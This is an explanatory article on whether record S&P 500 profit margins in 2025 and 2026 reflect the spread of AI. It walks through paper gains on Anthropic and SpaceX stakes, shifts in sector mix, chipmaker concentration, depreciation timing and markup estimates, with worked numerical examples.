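# Why corporate profit margins are weak evidence of how far AI has spread

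## What would make profit margins evidence that AI is spreading?

A company's profit margin is its profit as a share of its revenue. A shop that takes in $100 and keeps $8 after costs has a margin of 8%. Large American companies publish their accounts every three months, so margins are one of the quicker measures of how business is going. Since generative AI came into wide use in 2023, investors have searched those accounts for signs that companies are benefiting from it. In 2026 the average margin of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, reached its highest level since at least 2009, and market strategists disagree about how much AI contributed.

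Mike Wilson, the top stock strategist at the bank Morgan Stanley, expects wider margins to depend "less on early-cycle operating leverage and more on AI adoption", according to a note quoted in The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* (2026). Operating leverage is the tendency of profit to grow faster than sales because rent and other fixed costs do not rise with each order. The bank estimates that adoption alone will add about one percentage point to margins through 2027. Mark Hackett of the fund company Nationwide thinks the change has already started. He calls 2026 the year AI began to be a source of profit for most companies and not only a cost, according to 龙's *华尔街多头信心大振*, an August 2026 report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

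Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concludes the opposite from the S&P 493, which is the S&P 500 without Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), he writes that the boom is "only showing up in the sellers' margins, not the buyers'". The columnist Larry Berman covered the same analysis for Canadian investors in October, in *Anthropic IPO coming, but AI having limited revenue and earnings impact* (2026). Slok argued in a June note, *AI* (2026), that AI companies' current valuations depend wholly on the expectation that the S&P 493 will one day earn wider margins.

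### What a margin measures

Accountants calculate three margins, and AI can move one without moving the others. Here is a year at an invented distribution company.

| Line | $ million | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cost of the goods it sells | −600 | |
| Gross profit | 400 | 40% (gross margin) |
| Operating expenses: office and support staff, software, rent, depreciation | −280 | |
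| Operating profit | 120 | 12% (operating margin) |
| Interest | −20 | |
| Tax | −25 | |
| Net profit | 75 | 7.5% (net margin) |

Suppose the company buys an AI system that answers customers' questions. It saves $30 million in pay and costs $10 million in licences. Operating profit rises to $140 million and the operating margin to 14%. The gross margin stays at 40%, because the company counts support staff as an operating expense. The same saving would also widen the gross margin at a call-centre contractor, where answering questions is the product.

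Now suppose that the company buys no AI but owns shares in a start-up, and those shares gain $40 million in value. Accounting rules may count this unrealised gain (a rise in the value of an asset still held) as profit. After tax at 25%, the net margin rises from 7.5% to 10.5%, more than it did with the AI system, while the operating margin does not change. In practice, unrealised gains at two companies raised the S&P 500's net margin for the second quarter of 2026 from 15.0% to 16.9%, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026). Even 15.0% would be a record, and FactSet, the data company behind the figures, ranks the third quarter's margin second in more than 15 years. The operating margin is therefore a better measure of AI's effect on operations than the net margin.

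The profit margin of an index is the total profit of its companies divided by their total revenue. It therefore changes with the sector mix, the share of revenue that each industry earns, even if no company's margin changes.

The national accounts, the government's statistics on the whole economy, usually measure corporate profit as a share of value added, which is revenue minus what a company buys from other companies and uses up in production. If the distributor spends $500 million of its $1 billion revenue on such purchases, its value added is $500 million. Its operating profit of $120 million is then 24% of value added but 12% of revenue. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, treats the profit share of value added as a reasonable proxy for margins over long periods, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The national accounts also include unlisted corporations and exclude gains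 on shares, so an increase in the S&P 500's net margin that comes from a rising portfolio doesn't appear in them.

Economists who study competition mostly prefer the markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. If one more unit costs $0.80 to make and sells for $1.00, the markup is 1.25. The markup leaves out fixed costs, so a company that spends heavily on software and training to make each additional unit cheaper may raise its markup and lower its margin in the same year. Anyone can look up a company's margin, but economists have to estimate its markup because company accounts do not list the cost of one more unit.

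### From a capable system to a reported profit

Newspaper accounts of "AI progress" often run together several things that are separate. Capability is what AI systems can do in tests, whether or not any company uses them for it. Adoption is a company's use of AI for any purpose, however slight. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability into everyday production, and it depends on how deeply companies use AI as well as on how many do. For a wider margin to show diffusion, all of this has to happen:

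1. AI systems become capable of some of the work that companies do.
2. Companies adopt them.
3. Companies use them deeply enough to change how the work gets done.
4. The change lowers costs or improves what the company sells.
5. The company keeps the gain, instead of passing it to customers, workers or suppliers.
6. The gain reaches reported profit and is large enough to stand out.

Companies do not adopt more capable AI if they decide not to pay for it. According to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026), Slok wrote in October that mainstream companies were already cutting back on tokens, the units of text by which suppliers bill, because they did not need the latest models and thought the bill was hurting their margins. If so, the newest systems could improve greatly without affecting these companies' accounts.

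Even a company where only one team drafts emails with a chatbot counts as an AI adopter. The broker E*TRADE tells its clients that deep adoption may take usable data, staff training, security and redesigned workflows, which a subscription doesn't provide. Surveys suggest that few companies have adopted AI this deeply. S&P Global (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of companies claimed to use AI and 97% reported little or no measurable gain in productivity. If the same companies answered both questions, at least 87% claimed to use AI but reported little or no gain. A 2025 MIT study, which Fortune (2026) calls controversial, found that only 5% of companies earned a meaningful return on their generative AI pilots. These figures depend partly on what companies measure, since a company that never timed the old process cannot report a gain from the new one.

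A company can use AI deeply without lowering its costs, at least for a while. Companies pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, so measured results may dip before they rise, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*, reports that Slok leaves open whether AI is following one. The benefit may also be better quality rather than lower costs. An insurer that settles claims in an hour instead of a week, for the same premium, has a better product but the same revenue until customers start to switch.

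At the logistics company C.H. Robinson, AI seems to have raised productivity and, in turn, profit. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that AI had raised employee productivity by 45% since 2022, and the company has reported double-digit annual growth in earnings per share (net profit divided by the number of shares) since 2023. Shipping was in a slump during that time, so the growth is hard to attribute to a good market. But this is management's own account of its success, and earnings per share can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

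Profit margins also depend on who keeps the saving from AI. Suppose the distributor's competitors buy the same system that saved it $20 million and start to undercut it. The distributor cuts prices by 2% and sells the same quantity. Revenue is now $980 million, costs are $860 million, and operating profit is $120 million again. The margin is 12.2%, against 12% before AI. Economists call the share of a cost change that reaches customers the pass-through. Here it is complete, so customers receive the whole saving even though the AI system works as well as it did when the margin was 14%. Pricing power, the ability to raise prices faster than costs without losing much business, protects a company from this. Margins typically widen when prices rise faster than the cost of materials and labour, as David Kostin of Goldman Sachs wrote in a note reprinted by TKer (2025), a stock market newsletter,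 and that can happen without AI.

Last, the gain from AI has to be distinguishable in company accounts from everything else that affects profit. In May 2026, DeBusschere, Herlihy and colleagues counted 12 companies that had put a number on AI's contribution to their first-quarter margins, and added that the market was already extrapolating from those figures (*Quantifying the Margin Boost from AI and the Impact on Fair Value*).

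As a rough illustration, if four in five companies completed each of the five steps from capability to reported profit, only about one in three would complete them all. An analyst who sees only a flat margin cannot tell which step failed.

### How much a record margin should change anyone's mind

An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

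likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

The odds of the claim after seeing the evidence should equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 raises a 50% probability to 91%, and a ratio of 1 leaves any probability unchanged. Evidence with a ratio near 1 is therefore weak, even if the observation is striking.

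Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that American companies are making broad, productive use of AI. Suppose also, for illustration, that record profit margins are 60% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false. Record margins would then multiply the reader's even odds by 60/50, or 1.2, and raise the probability to about 55%. The absence of a record would be 40% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, so it would multiply the odds by 0.8 and lower the probability to about 44%. Under these assumptions, margins should move the reader's estimate by only five or six percentage points in either direction.

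The probability of record margins without broad use of AI is set as high as 50% mainly because margins were rising long before AI was widely used. *The Great American Profit Machine*, by Weisberger and Pandey, describes 30 years of expansion in S&P 500 margins, most of it within sectors and supported by favourable economic conditions, and treats AI as a possible future driver. The asset manager Robeco, explaining the record operating margin of 15% in the year to March 2026, lists a shift towards high-margin sectors and resilient pricing power before efficiency, which it attributes to digitalisation and leaner organisations in general.

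The 60% is more open to challenge, though even forecasters who believe in AI's effect have expected it to be small at first. Bloomberg's *Goldman's Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025) reported Goldman Sachs's forecast that earnings per share would grow 12% in 2026, with AI productivity gains supplying about 0.4 points of that. If that is right, 2026 would have looked much the same without those gains. For 2027, Goldman expects AI to supply 1.5 points of 10% growth, which is no longer negligible. Some estimates are already much higher. 龙 cites the research firm 22V, where DeBusschere and colleagues work, for a lift to margins of about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who trusts that figure might raise the 60% to 75%. That would make the ratio 1.5 and leave the reader 60% confident, which is still a long way from settled.

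Several record quarters are not strong evidence either. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 2.5, enough to raise the probability that AI is spreading from 50% to 71%. But successive quarters share the same sector mix and most of the same prices, so the fifth record adds very little to the first.

Stronger evidence would be a pattern in margins that would be surprising if AI were having no effect. The obvious candidate is a difference between companies that use AI and similar companies that don't, and Morgan Stanley has tried something like this comparison. *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 3,600 stocks by their relation to AI. Operating margins at the adopters widened by 3.1 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, compared with 1.5 points for the MSCI World, an index of companies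 in rich countries. The paper presents this result under the heading "AI Adoption Drives Fundamentals".

The gap is large, but the way Morgan Stanley chose the groups would produce some of it even if AI had no effect. The bank's own analysts decide which companies are adopters and how much AI matters to each, and they revise those judgments every six months as they hear from management. They made the latest ones in December 2025, after seeing most of that year's results. A company with widening margins and a chief executive who credits AI is surely more likely to be labeled an adopter than a company with the same software and a bad year. The adopters also include companies that sell AI as well as use it. For its charts of earnings forecasts, the bank kept only adopters with high or neutral pricing power, which excludes many of the companies that would have had to pass their gains on to customers.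 The analysts' consensus for 2027 is that adopters' margins will grow by less than the index's, 0.9 points against 1.3, though Byrd and colleagues think the consensus is too low.

One mistake in using margins to gauge the spread of AI is to credit AI use for margins that rose without it. This is especially easy with AI suppliers, the companies that sell chips, cloud computing or models. Deutsche Bank estimated that companies benefiting from the AI boom, including chipmakers, electrical equipment makers and construction firms, increased their earnings by 50% in the first quarter of 2026 (The Star, *Strong US profits drive stocks to record highs*, 2026). A data centre builder earns that money when the customer pays for the building, whether or not any business ever does useful work with the computers inside.

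The other error is to conclude from flat margins that AI users, the companies that buy AI to do other work, are getting nothing from it. The gains may have gone into lower prices, as with the distributor, or the company may not have disclosed them. Johnson (2026), writing for FactSet, went through insurers' second-quarter earnings calls and found seven companies that discussed AI, some of which credited it with better margins. None gave a figure in dollars or basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that tied AI to its results. Johnson concludes only that these insurers have yet to publish the evidence, not that AI isn't working for them.

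## Where did the record margins of 2025 and 2026 come from?

The net margin of the S&P 500, which FactSet has tracked since 2009, set a new high in each of the four quarters from July 2025 to June 2026.

| Quarter | Early figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| Q4 2025 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 13.4% (27 April) | 14.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 15.7% (28 July) | 17.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 14.9% (estimate, 4 September) | second-highest on record |

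John Butters, FactSet's senior earnings analyst, publishes S&P 500 profit margins throughout each earnings season. The early figures are "blended", meaning they combine reported results with analysts' estimates for companies that haven't yet reported. The index's margin can therefore move when a large company reports a profit far from its estimate. In February 2026, analysts expected quarterly margins of 13.2% to 14.2% for the year (Butters, 2026, *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years*). The actual second-quarter margin was about three percentage points above their forecast, and most of that gap came from two companies' shareholdings.

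### Paper gains on Anthropic and SpaceX

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Alphabet also owns part of the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2018, American accounting rules have required companies to count unrealised gains on such stakes as profit. If the stake is in a private company, the owner updates its value when a new funding round sets a price.

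| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet's net profit | $62.6 billion | $112.1 billion |
| Alphabet's gains on shares, before tax | $36.9 billion | $99 billion |
| The same gains after tax | about $28.7 billion | $77.1 billion |
| Amazon's gains on Anthropic, before tax | $16.8 billion | $53.4 billion |

Nearly half of Alphabet's first-quarter profit came from a revaluation of shares it held, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*. In the second quarter, the proportion was more than two-thirds. Amazon's first-quarter gain on its Anthropic stake was more than half of its pre-tax profit.

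Amazon's earnings release named Anthropic as the source of its first-quarter gain, and FactSet attributes the second-quarter gain mainly to Anthropic too. Alphabet's second-quarter gain is harder to trace. Axios' *The AI-driven boom in profits comes with some caveats* attributes it primarily to SpaceX. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, names both companies and calls the split unclear. FactSet mentions only "equity securities".

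A rough calculation supports Roytburg's caution. Alphabet owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and SpaceX's valuation rose from $400 billion to $1.77 trillion in about a year, which would have raised the value of Alphabet's stake by up to $82 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion, which would have added up to $86 billion to Alphabet's estimated 14% stake. Both figures are upper limits, since Alphabet may have booked part of each increase in earlier quarters and new investors dilute old stakes. On these numbers, either stake could account for most of the $99 billion but not all of it.

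The gains had a large effect on the index. On 28 July, after Alphabet's results but before Amazon's, the blended margin was 15.7%, or 14.4% without Alphabet, according to Butters. After Amazon's results, it was 16.9% with both companies and 15.0% without them, according to First Trust. Leaving out a whole company also removes its ordinary business, so subtracting only the gains is more precise. Analysts' estimates for the third quarter, $794.5 billion of earnings at a margin of 14.9%, imply index revenue of about $5.3 trillion. If second-quarter revenue was similar, and Amazon's gain was taxed at the same rate as Alphabet's, the two companies' gains added about 2.2 points to the second-quarter margin and about 0.8 points to the first-quarter margin.

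Without the paper gains, the margin would have been about 14.0% in the first quarter and 14.8% in the second. It would still have widened, but by about 0.8 points instead of 2.2.

The same holds for growth in earnings. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) recorded a jump in expected growth for the whole index from 24.8% to 37.9% in the week when Alphabet reported. According to Butters, the figure had reached 52.0% by 28 August, the highest since 2021, and was still very high without Alphabet and Amazon, at 33.8%.

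FactSet includes unrealised gains in some companies' profits but not in others', because it follows the basis that most analysts use for each company. For Alphabet and Amazon, it uses profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which includes these gains. For Nvidia, it uses an adjusted figure that excludes them. Nvidia gained more than $7.5 billion on its holdings in the second quarter, about as much as the combined profits of the 70 least profitable companies in the index, according to Axios' *Big earnings failed to answer the big AI questions*, but FactSet's growth rate excludes all of it. The index's margin therefore combines profits measured in different ways.

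Smaller one-off items also raised the second-quarter total. The satellite company EchoStar recorded a non-cash gain of $9.7 billion when it removed a business from its consolidated accounts. Before any tax, that gain added nearly 0.2 points to the index's margin. Nike earned $0.72 a share, of which $0.52 was an expected refund of import tariffs, Butters noted.

The profit that Alphabet and Amazon report from their Anthropic shares is a poor measure of how much companies are using AI. The share price depends partly on how much businesses pay for Anthropic's models, so a rise in it is some evidence of AI use. But Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Fortune that the two companies can influence the value of their own asset, because their investments help set the price at which they then record a profit. Alphabet has invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and committed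 up to $30 billion more, and Anthropic has agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google's cloud business. The relationship therefore raises Alphabet's profit both as a gain on shares and as cloud revenue, and neither depends on what Anthropic's customers accomplish with AI.

### Sector mix and margins within sectors

In the last quarter of 2025, the S&P 500's margin rose from 13.1% to a record 13.2%, even though margins narrowed in eight of its eleven sectors. Compared with a year earlier, margins had narrowed in six sectors, widened in four and stayed the same in one.

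The index's margin is an average that counts each sector in proportion to its revenue. Write w for a sector's share of total revenue and m for its margin. The average margin M is the sum of w × m over all sectors. Now let the share change by Δw and the margin by Δm. The sector's contribution becomes:

(w + Δw)(m + Δm) = wm + wΔm + Δw·m + Δw·Δm

Subtracting the old contribution, wm, and adding up the sectors gives the change in the average. The revenue shares always add up to 100%, so the changes in share add up to zero, and replacing m with m − M in the middle term leaves the total the same. That replacement makes each sector's figure easier to interpret, because a sector then raises the average if it grows faster than the others and has an above-average margin. The result is:

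change in M = Σ w·Δm + Σ Δw·(m − M) + Σ Δw·Δm

Economists call these the within-sector, between-sector and interaction terms. The within-sector term is how much the overall margin would have changed if every sector had kept its old share of revenue. The between-sector term is the effect of the change in sector mix alone. The interaction term is positive when the sectors that gain revenue share are also the ones whose margins widen.

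Suppose technology companies earn 20% of all revenue at a margin of 25%, and other companies earn the remaining 80% at a margin of 10%. The average margin is 13%. If technology companies then grow to 25% of revenue and their margin widens to 28%, while the margin of other companies stays at 10%, the average rises to 14.5%.

| Term | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-sector | 20% × 3 | 0.60 |
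| Between-sector | 5% × (25 − 13) for technology, plus −5% × (10 − 13) for the rest | 0.75 |
| Interaction | 5% × 3 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.50 |

Half of the increase comes from a change in the mix of companies. None of it comes from companies outside technology, even though the headline would be that American margins had widened by 1.5 percentage points.

The actual figures for 2026 have a similar pattern. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, gives analysts' estimates for the third quarter in enough detail for a rough decomposition. Dividing a sector's expected earnings by its expected margin gives its revenue, and the growth rates then give revenue and earnings a year before. Information technology, the sector that contains Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron, grew from about 12.0% of the index's revenue to 14.9%. Its margin widened from 27.5% to 32.1%. The index's margin rose by 1.9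 points, from 13.0% to 14.9%:

| Source of the change, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Wider margin in information technology | 0.55 |
| Wider margin in energy (8.1% to 13.9%) | 0.39 |
| Wider margin in the other nine sectors together (11.2% to 11.7%) | 0.38 |
| Sector mix | 0.46 |
| Interaction | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.92 |

The estimates date from early September, before most companies reported, so they aren't reliable to the second decimal place. Information technology accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.9 points, counting its wider margin, its growing share of revenue and its part of the interaction between the two. The war with Iran raised the price of oil, which was 25% higher than a year earlier and accounts for most of energy's 0.4 points.

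The other nine sectors, which include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as well as banks, shops, hospitals and factories, contributed the remaining 0.4 points or so. Part of that reflects unusual items. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta took a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion, FactSet reported, which lowered that quarter's margin by about 0.3 points and makes the later increase look larger. A $10.7 billion gain that Alphabet booked in the same quarter has the opposite effect, worth nearly 0.2 points after tax. Without both items, the nine sectors contributed about 0.2 points. Excluding a heavy loss at EchoStar a year earlier would reduce that further. If AI widened margins among its users in these sectors, either the average effect was small or other costs and price cuts hid it.

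Margins in the nine sectors did not move together. Health care had a margin of 6.9% in the fourth quarter of 2025, against a five-year average of 9.2%. As of late July 2026, its second-quarter margin was 6.3%, down from 8.1% a year before, and it was the only sector with falling earnings that quarter. Analysts expected 8.1% for the third quarter, still below the five-year average. But one drugmaker can distort the sector's margin for a quarter (Gilead Sciences lost $6.75 a share in the second), and these margins don't measure how well hospitals and insurers use AI.

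Industrial companies had a margin of 12.5% in the last quarter of 2025, against a five-year average of 9.3%. Axios found that the construction of AI infrastructure was driving the improvement in their profits too, so the higher margin is not necessarily a sign that AI was improving ordinary businesses. The margin had fallen back to 10.7% by the middle of 2026.

Weisberger and Pandey, of the research firm BCA, found that margins rose mostly within sectors over 30 years. The importance of the mix in 2026 seems to conflict with this, but a single year of extraordinary growth in chip sales can differ from a 30-year trend. In the 2026 figures, too, most of the rise came within sectors, with the three within-sector lines adding up to 1.3 of the 1.9 points.

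However, a sector's margin can rise without any company's margin rising, if the companies with higher margins grow faster than the rest. Suppose chipmakers earn 30% of the technology sector's revenue at a margin of 45%, and the other companies earn the rest at 20%. The sector's margin is 27.5%. If the chipmakers' revenue grows by 80% and the others' by 15%, with every company's margin unchanged, the sector's margin rises to 30.0%. A decomposition by sector would count all of that 2.5-point rise as a within-sector improvement.

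The invented growth rates are close to the real ones. For the third quarter of 2026, analysts expected revenue to grow by 80% at semiconductor companies, 18% at software companies and 3% at IT services companies. Some of the 0.55 points attributed to wider margins in technology therefore probably comes from a shift towards chipmakers, and measuring how much would require a decomposition by company. BCA's finding that most of the rise over 30 years happened within sectors likewise doesn't show how much came from companies that improved and how much from already profitable companies that took a larger share of their industry.

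### Two chipmakers and a third of the growth

Profit growth is even more concentrated than the sector figures suggest. For the third quarter of 2026, analysts expected Nvidia and Micron to supply 34% of the increase in the S&P 500's profits, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised by the Korean site iNews24 in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망* (정, 2026). Micron's quarterly profit had risen more than tenfold in a year, and analysts expected Nvidia's to rise by 90%. They expected the index's profits to grow by 29% with the two companies and 20% without them.

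Ten companies accounted for two-thirds of the increase. They included Meta and the chipmaker Broadcom, as well as ExxonMobil and Chevron, which benefited from high oil prices. According to *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026), Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI infrastructure stocks would contribute more than half of the growth in earnings per share.

Chip companies accounted for most of the expected earnings growth in information technology. Analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 62.6%, but by only 23.4% without chip companies. They expected earnings to grow by 13% at software companies, which sell AI and use it heavily to write code.

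Outside the ten largest contributors, profits were still set to grow by 10%. That is healthy growth, but margins widen only if profit grows faster than revenue. In the second quarter, revenue outside technology and energy had grown by 9.7%. If revenue outside the top ten grew at a similar rate, a 10% rise in profit would leave margins almost unchanged.

The usual comparison between the seven largest technology companies and the rest of the S&P 500 hides much of this concentration, because the other 493 include Micron, Broadcom, other chipmakers and the oil companies. In the second quarter, when the 493 increased their earnings by 31.8%, Micron was the third-largest contributor to growth in the whole index and Chevron the fifth. In early November, FactSet reported that third-quarter earnings were growing faster at the 493 than at the "Magnificent Seven". That is weak evidence that profits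 from AI are spreading to the companies that use it until the AI suppliers among the 493 are separated out.

Nvidia's and Micron's profits show that customers want far more computing power than they did a year ago. But some of those customers are building data centres in the hope of future demand, so chip sales reflect what buyers expect from AI at least as much as what anyone has done with it.

### Profits now, depreciation later

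When a company buys a data centre, it records the building and equipment as property and deducts their cost from profit gradually over their years of use, as depreciation. The seller counts the sale at once. In a boom, sellers therefore record their profits before buyers record most of their costs, so total profit rises even if nobody has yet found a good use for the equipment.

A chipmaker might spend 40 to make chips and sell them for 100. The buyer would use them for five years and deduct 20 a year.

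| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker's profit | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| Buyer's depreciation | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| Combined profit | +40 | −20 | −40 |

Combined profit rises by 40 in the first year and falls by 20 in each later year, relative to a world without the purchase. Over five years it is down by 40, which is what the chips cost to make. Only revenue or savings from using the chips can offset that loss. The buyer needs to gain 100 over the five years to break even, and no one can tell from the first year's accounts whether it will.

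The purchase affects margins just as much. Suppose all other business has revenue of 1,000 and profit of 100, a margin of 10%. In the year of the purchase, total revenue is 1,100 and profit is 140, so the margin is 12.7%. A year later, if the chips earn nothing and nobody buys more, revenue is 1,000 and profit is 80, so the margin is 8%.

Steady purchases only delay the reversal. If the buyer spends 100 on new chips every year, depreciation grows by 20 a year until it reaches 100, while the chipmaker's profit stays at 60 a year. Combined profit is 40 higher than it would have been without the purchases in the first year, 20 higher in the second, unchanged in the third, 20 lower in the fourth and 40 lower from the fifth onwards. The boost to profit lasts only if purchases keep accelerating. If they double every year, for example, it grows from 40 to 60, 100 and then 180.

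Four of the largest American technology companies spent $130.65 billion on capital projects in the first three months of 2026 and planned to spend nearly $700 billion over the year. If they spread $700 billion evenly over the year and wrote everything off over five years, only about $70 billion would count as costs that year. The true figure would be lower, because buildings last longer than chips. Chipmakers, builders and equipment firms would book the full $700 billion as sales, except for orders they had yet to fill. Many of the buyers and sellers are in the S&P 500, so the index's margin includes the sellers' profits right away but most of the buyers' costs only in later years.

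The principle extends to the whole economy. In the 1930s the Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out what total profits must equal if the national accounts are to balance. Everything a country produces is bought by households, by companies as investment, by the government or by foreigners, and the money from those sales becomes wages, profits or taxes. Workers either spend their wages or save them. Setting total spending equal to total income and cancelling the part that workers spend, which appears on both sides, leaves:

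profits after tax = net investment + spending by owners out of profits + government deficit + exports minus imports − workers' saving

Net investment is new investment minus depreciation. In the chip example, it is 100 − 20 = 80 in the first year. The chipmaker paid the 40 it spent to its workers. If they save all of it, profits rise by 80 − 40 = 40, as in the table. If they spend it, other companies sell more, and total profits rise by up to 80. In each later year, net investment and the change in profits are both −20.

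This is an identity, true by definition, so it does not prove that investment causes profits. But it does show that profits across an economy can rise with no change in efficiency, as long as companies invest more and the other terms do not offset the increase. Imports can offset it because an American company that buys chips made abroad adds to both investment and imports, so only the money that stays in the country supports American profits.

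Buyers' costs will eventually catch up, and the question for investors is whether revenue from AI will have caught up by then. Axios concluded that second-quarter results gave little conclusive evidence on whether end users will pay enough for AI to give the builders a decent return. Strong evidence of productive use would probably appear in the accounts of the companies paying for AI services, but most of the growth in those results was in the accounts of the builders' suppliers.

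### Profits as a share of GDP

The national accounts exclude gains on shares, so they help show how much of the profit boom came from something other than Anthropic's valuation. In the second quarter of 2026, after-tax profits in the whole economy were 18.2% higher than a year earlier, according to Phillips. FactSet put profit growth for the S&P 500 in the same quarter at 52.0%, or 33.8% without Alphabet and Amazon. Profit growth was therefore still strong on the measure that leaves out gains on shares.

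By the third quarter of 2026, after-tax profits had reached 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP). *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026) takes this figure from an analysis by Shawn Tully, Estrada's colleague at Fortune. The share was usually 6% to 7% from 1945 to 2003, and has averaged about 11% since 2010. Over the latest year, GDP grew by 6% to an annual rate of $33.06 trillion, while profits grew by 23% to $4.42 trillion. These growth rates imply that profits were about 11.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2025, so most of the rise from the post-2010 average to the 2026 record happened in a single year.

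Tully attributes the surge to the profits of the Magnificent Seven, to AI investment that benefited memory and software suppliers, and to the energy windfall from the war with Iran. Businesses also used more AI that year, so the timing alone cannot rule out AI use as a cause. Most of the doubling of the share since the post-war decades came before generative AI existed.

Forecasters disagree about whether profits' high share of GDP will last, and their reasons affect how well it can measure the spread of AI. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics thinks the share has risen permanently because workers have less bargaining power, "superstar" companies are more dominant, corporate taxes are lower and debt is cheaper. Market strategists expect profits to rise by another 25% by the end of 2027, which would take the share to about 15.7%.

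Rob Arnott of Syzygy Asset Management expects downward pressure on margins. He argues that when profits far outpace wages, political and economic demands grow for workers to get a larger share. Tully adds that very high margins attract competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are already developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. If they succeed, Nvidia's margin could fall sharply while computing gets cheaper for everyone who uses AI. The profit share might then decline even as AI becomes cheaper to adopt.

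## How can margins widen without any gain in productivity?

Paper gains and sector mix explain part of the record margins of 2025 and 2026, but many companies also earned more on their ordinary operations. An operating margin depends on the price of a product and its unit cost, which is the company's total operating cost divided by the number of units it sells:

operating margin = 1 − (unit cost ÷ price)

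Suppose a manufacturer charges $100 for a product that costs $87, a margin of 13%. Over the next year it raises the price by 5%, to $105, while its costs rise by 3%, to $89.61. The margin is now 14.7%, although each worker produces the same amount as before. At this company, each percentage point by which prices outpace costs adds nearly 0.9 points to the margin.

Higher productivity would also widen the margin, because the labour cost of each product is hourly pay divided by output per hour. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs the company $87, of which $30 is pay. If prices and wages stay the same, output per hour would have to rise by about 6% to lift the margin from 13% to 14.7%. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a wider margin came from productivity or from changes in prices or wages, because most companies publish their sales in dollars but not the quantities sold.

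In July 2026, analysts expected the S&P 500's earnings per share to grow by 24% over the year, according to AllianceBernstein's *US Stocks* (2026). Revenue growth would account for 9.6 points of that, and wider operating margins for more than half. Since 1991, revenue has usually been the larger source of earnings growth. AllianceBernstein adds that earlier peaks in margins, in the late 1990s, 2007 and 2018, came just before stretches of disappointing earnings.

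Profits have also grown in industries besides technology. Ricardo Marto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in 2025 that retail and wholesale trade, construction, manufacturing and health care had driven the recent surge in American profits. In April 2026 he said that the surge had continued in most of those sectors. One possible explanation, according to the Miami Herald's *Corporate profits are at record highs. These 4 factors could sink them* (2026), is that technology is raising profits outside the technology sector. The article's other explanations, none of which requires AI, are the absence of an ordinary recession since 2009, growing market power, and lower taxes and interest rates.

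### How economists estimate pricing power

TKer's *Companies are cashing in on consumers' unwillingness to bargain shop* describes a research note in which Goldman Sachs economists point to evidence that American companies have raised their markups for decades while shoppers have become less sensitive to price. People with higher incomes spend less time looking for bargains. The economist Kunal Sangani estimates that higher and more unequal incomes raised the average retail markup by about eight percentage points between 1980 and 2018.

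The best-known estimate for the whole economy comes from De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Their method avoids the need to observe the cost of one more unit. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible buys an input, such as materials, until the last unit of it costs exactly what its extra output is worth at marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). It follows that:

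input's share of revenue = θ × (marginal cost ÷ price)

Here θ is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of the input. The markup is price divided by marginal cost, so:

markup = θ ÷ (input's share of revenue)

The revenue share comes from company accounts. De Loecker and his co-authors used "cost of goods sold", the direct cost of production, as the input and estimated θ statistically for each broad industry and year. If θ is 0.85, a company that spends 70% of its revenue on these costs has a markup of 1.21, and one that spends 53% has a markup of 1.60.

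"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) found that the average markup across listed American companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median markup did not change. A minority of companies with high markups raised them further, and sales moved towards those companies. The average profit rate, after all costs including capital, rose from about 1% of sales to 8%.

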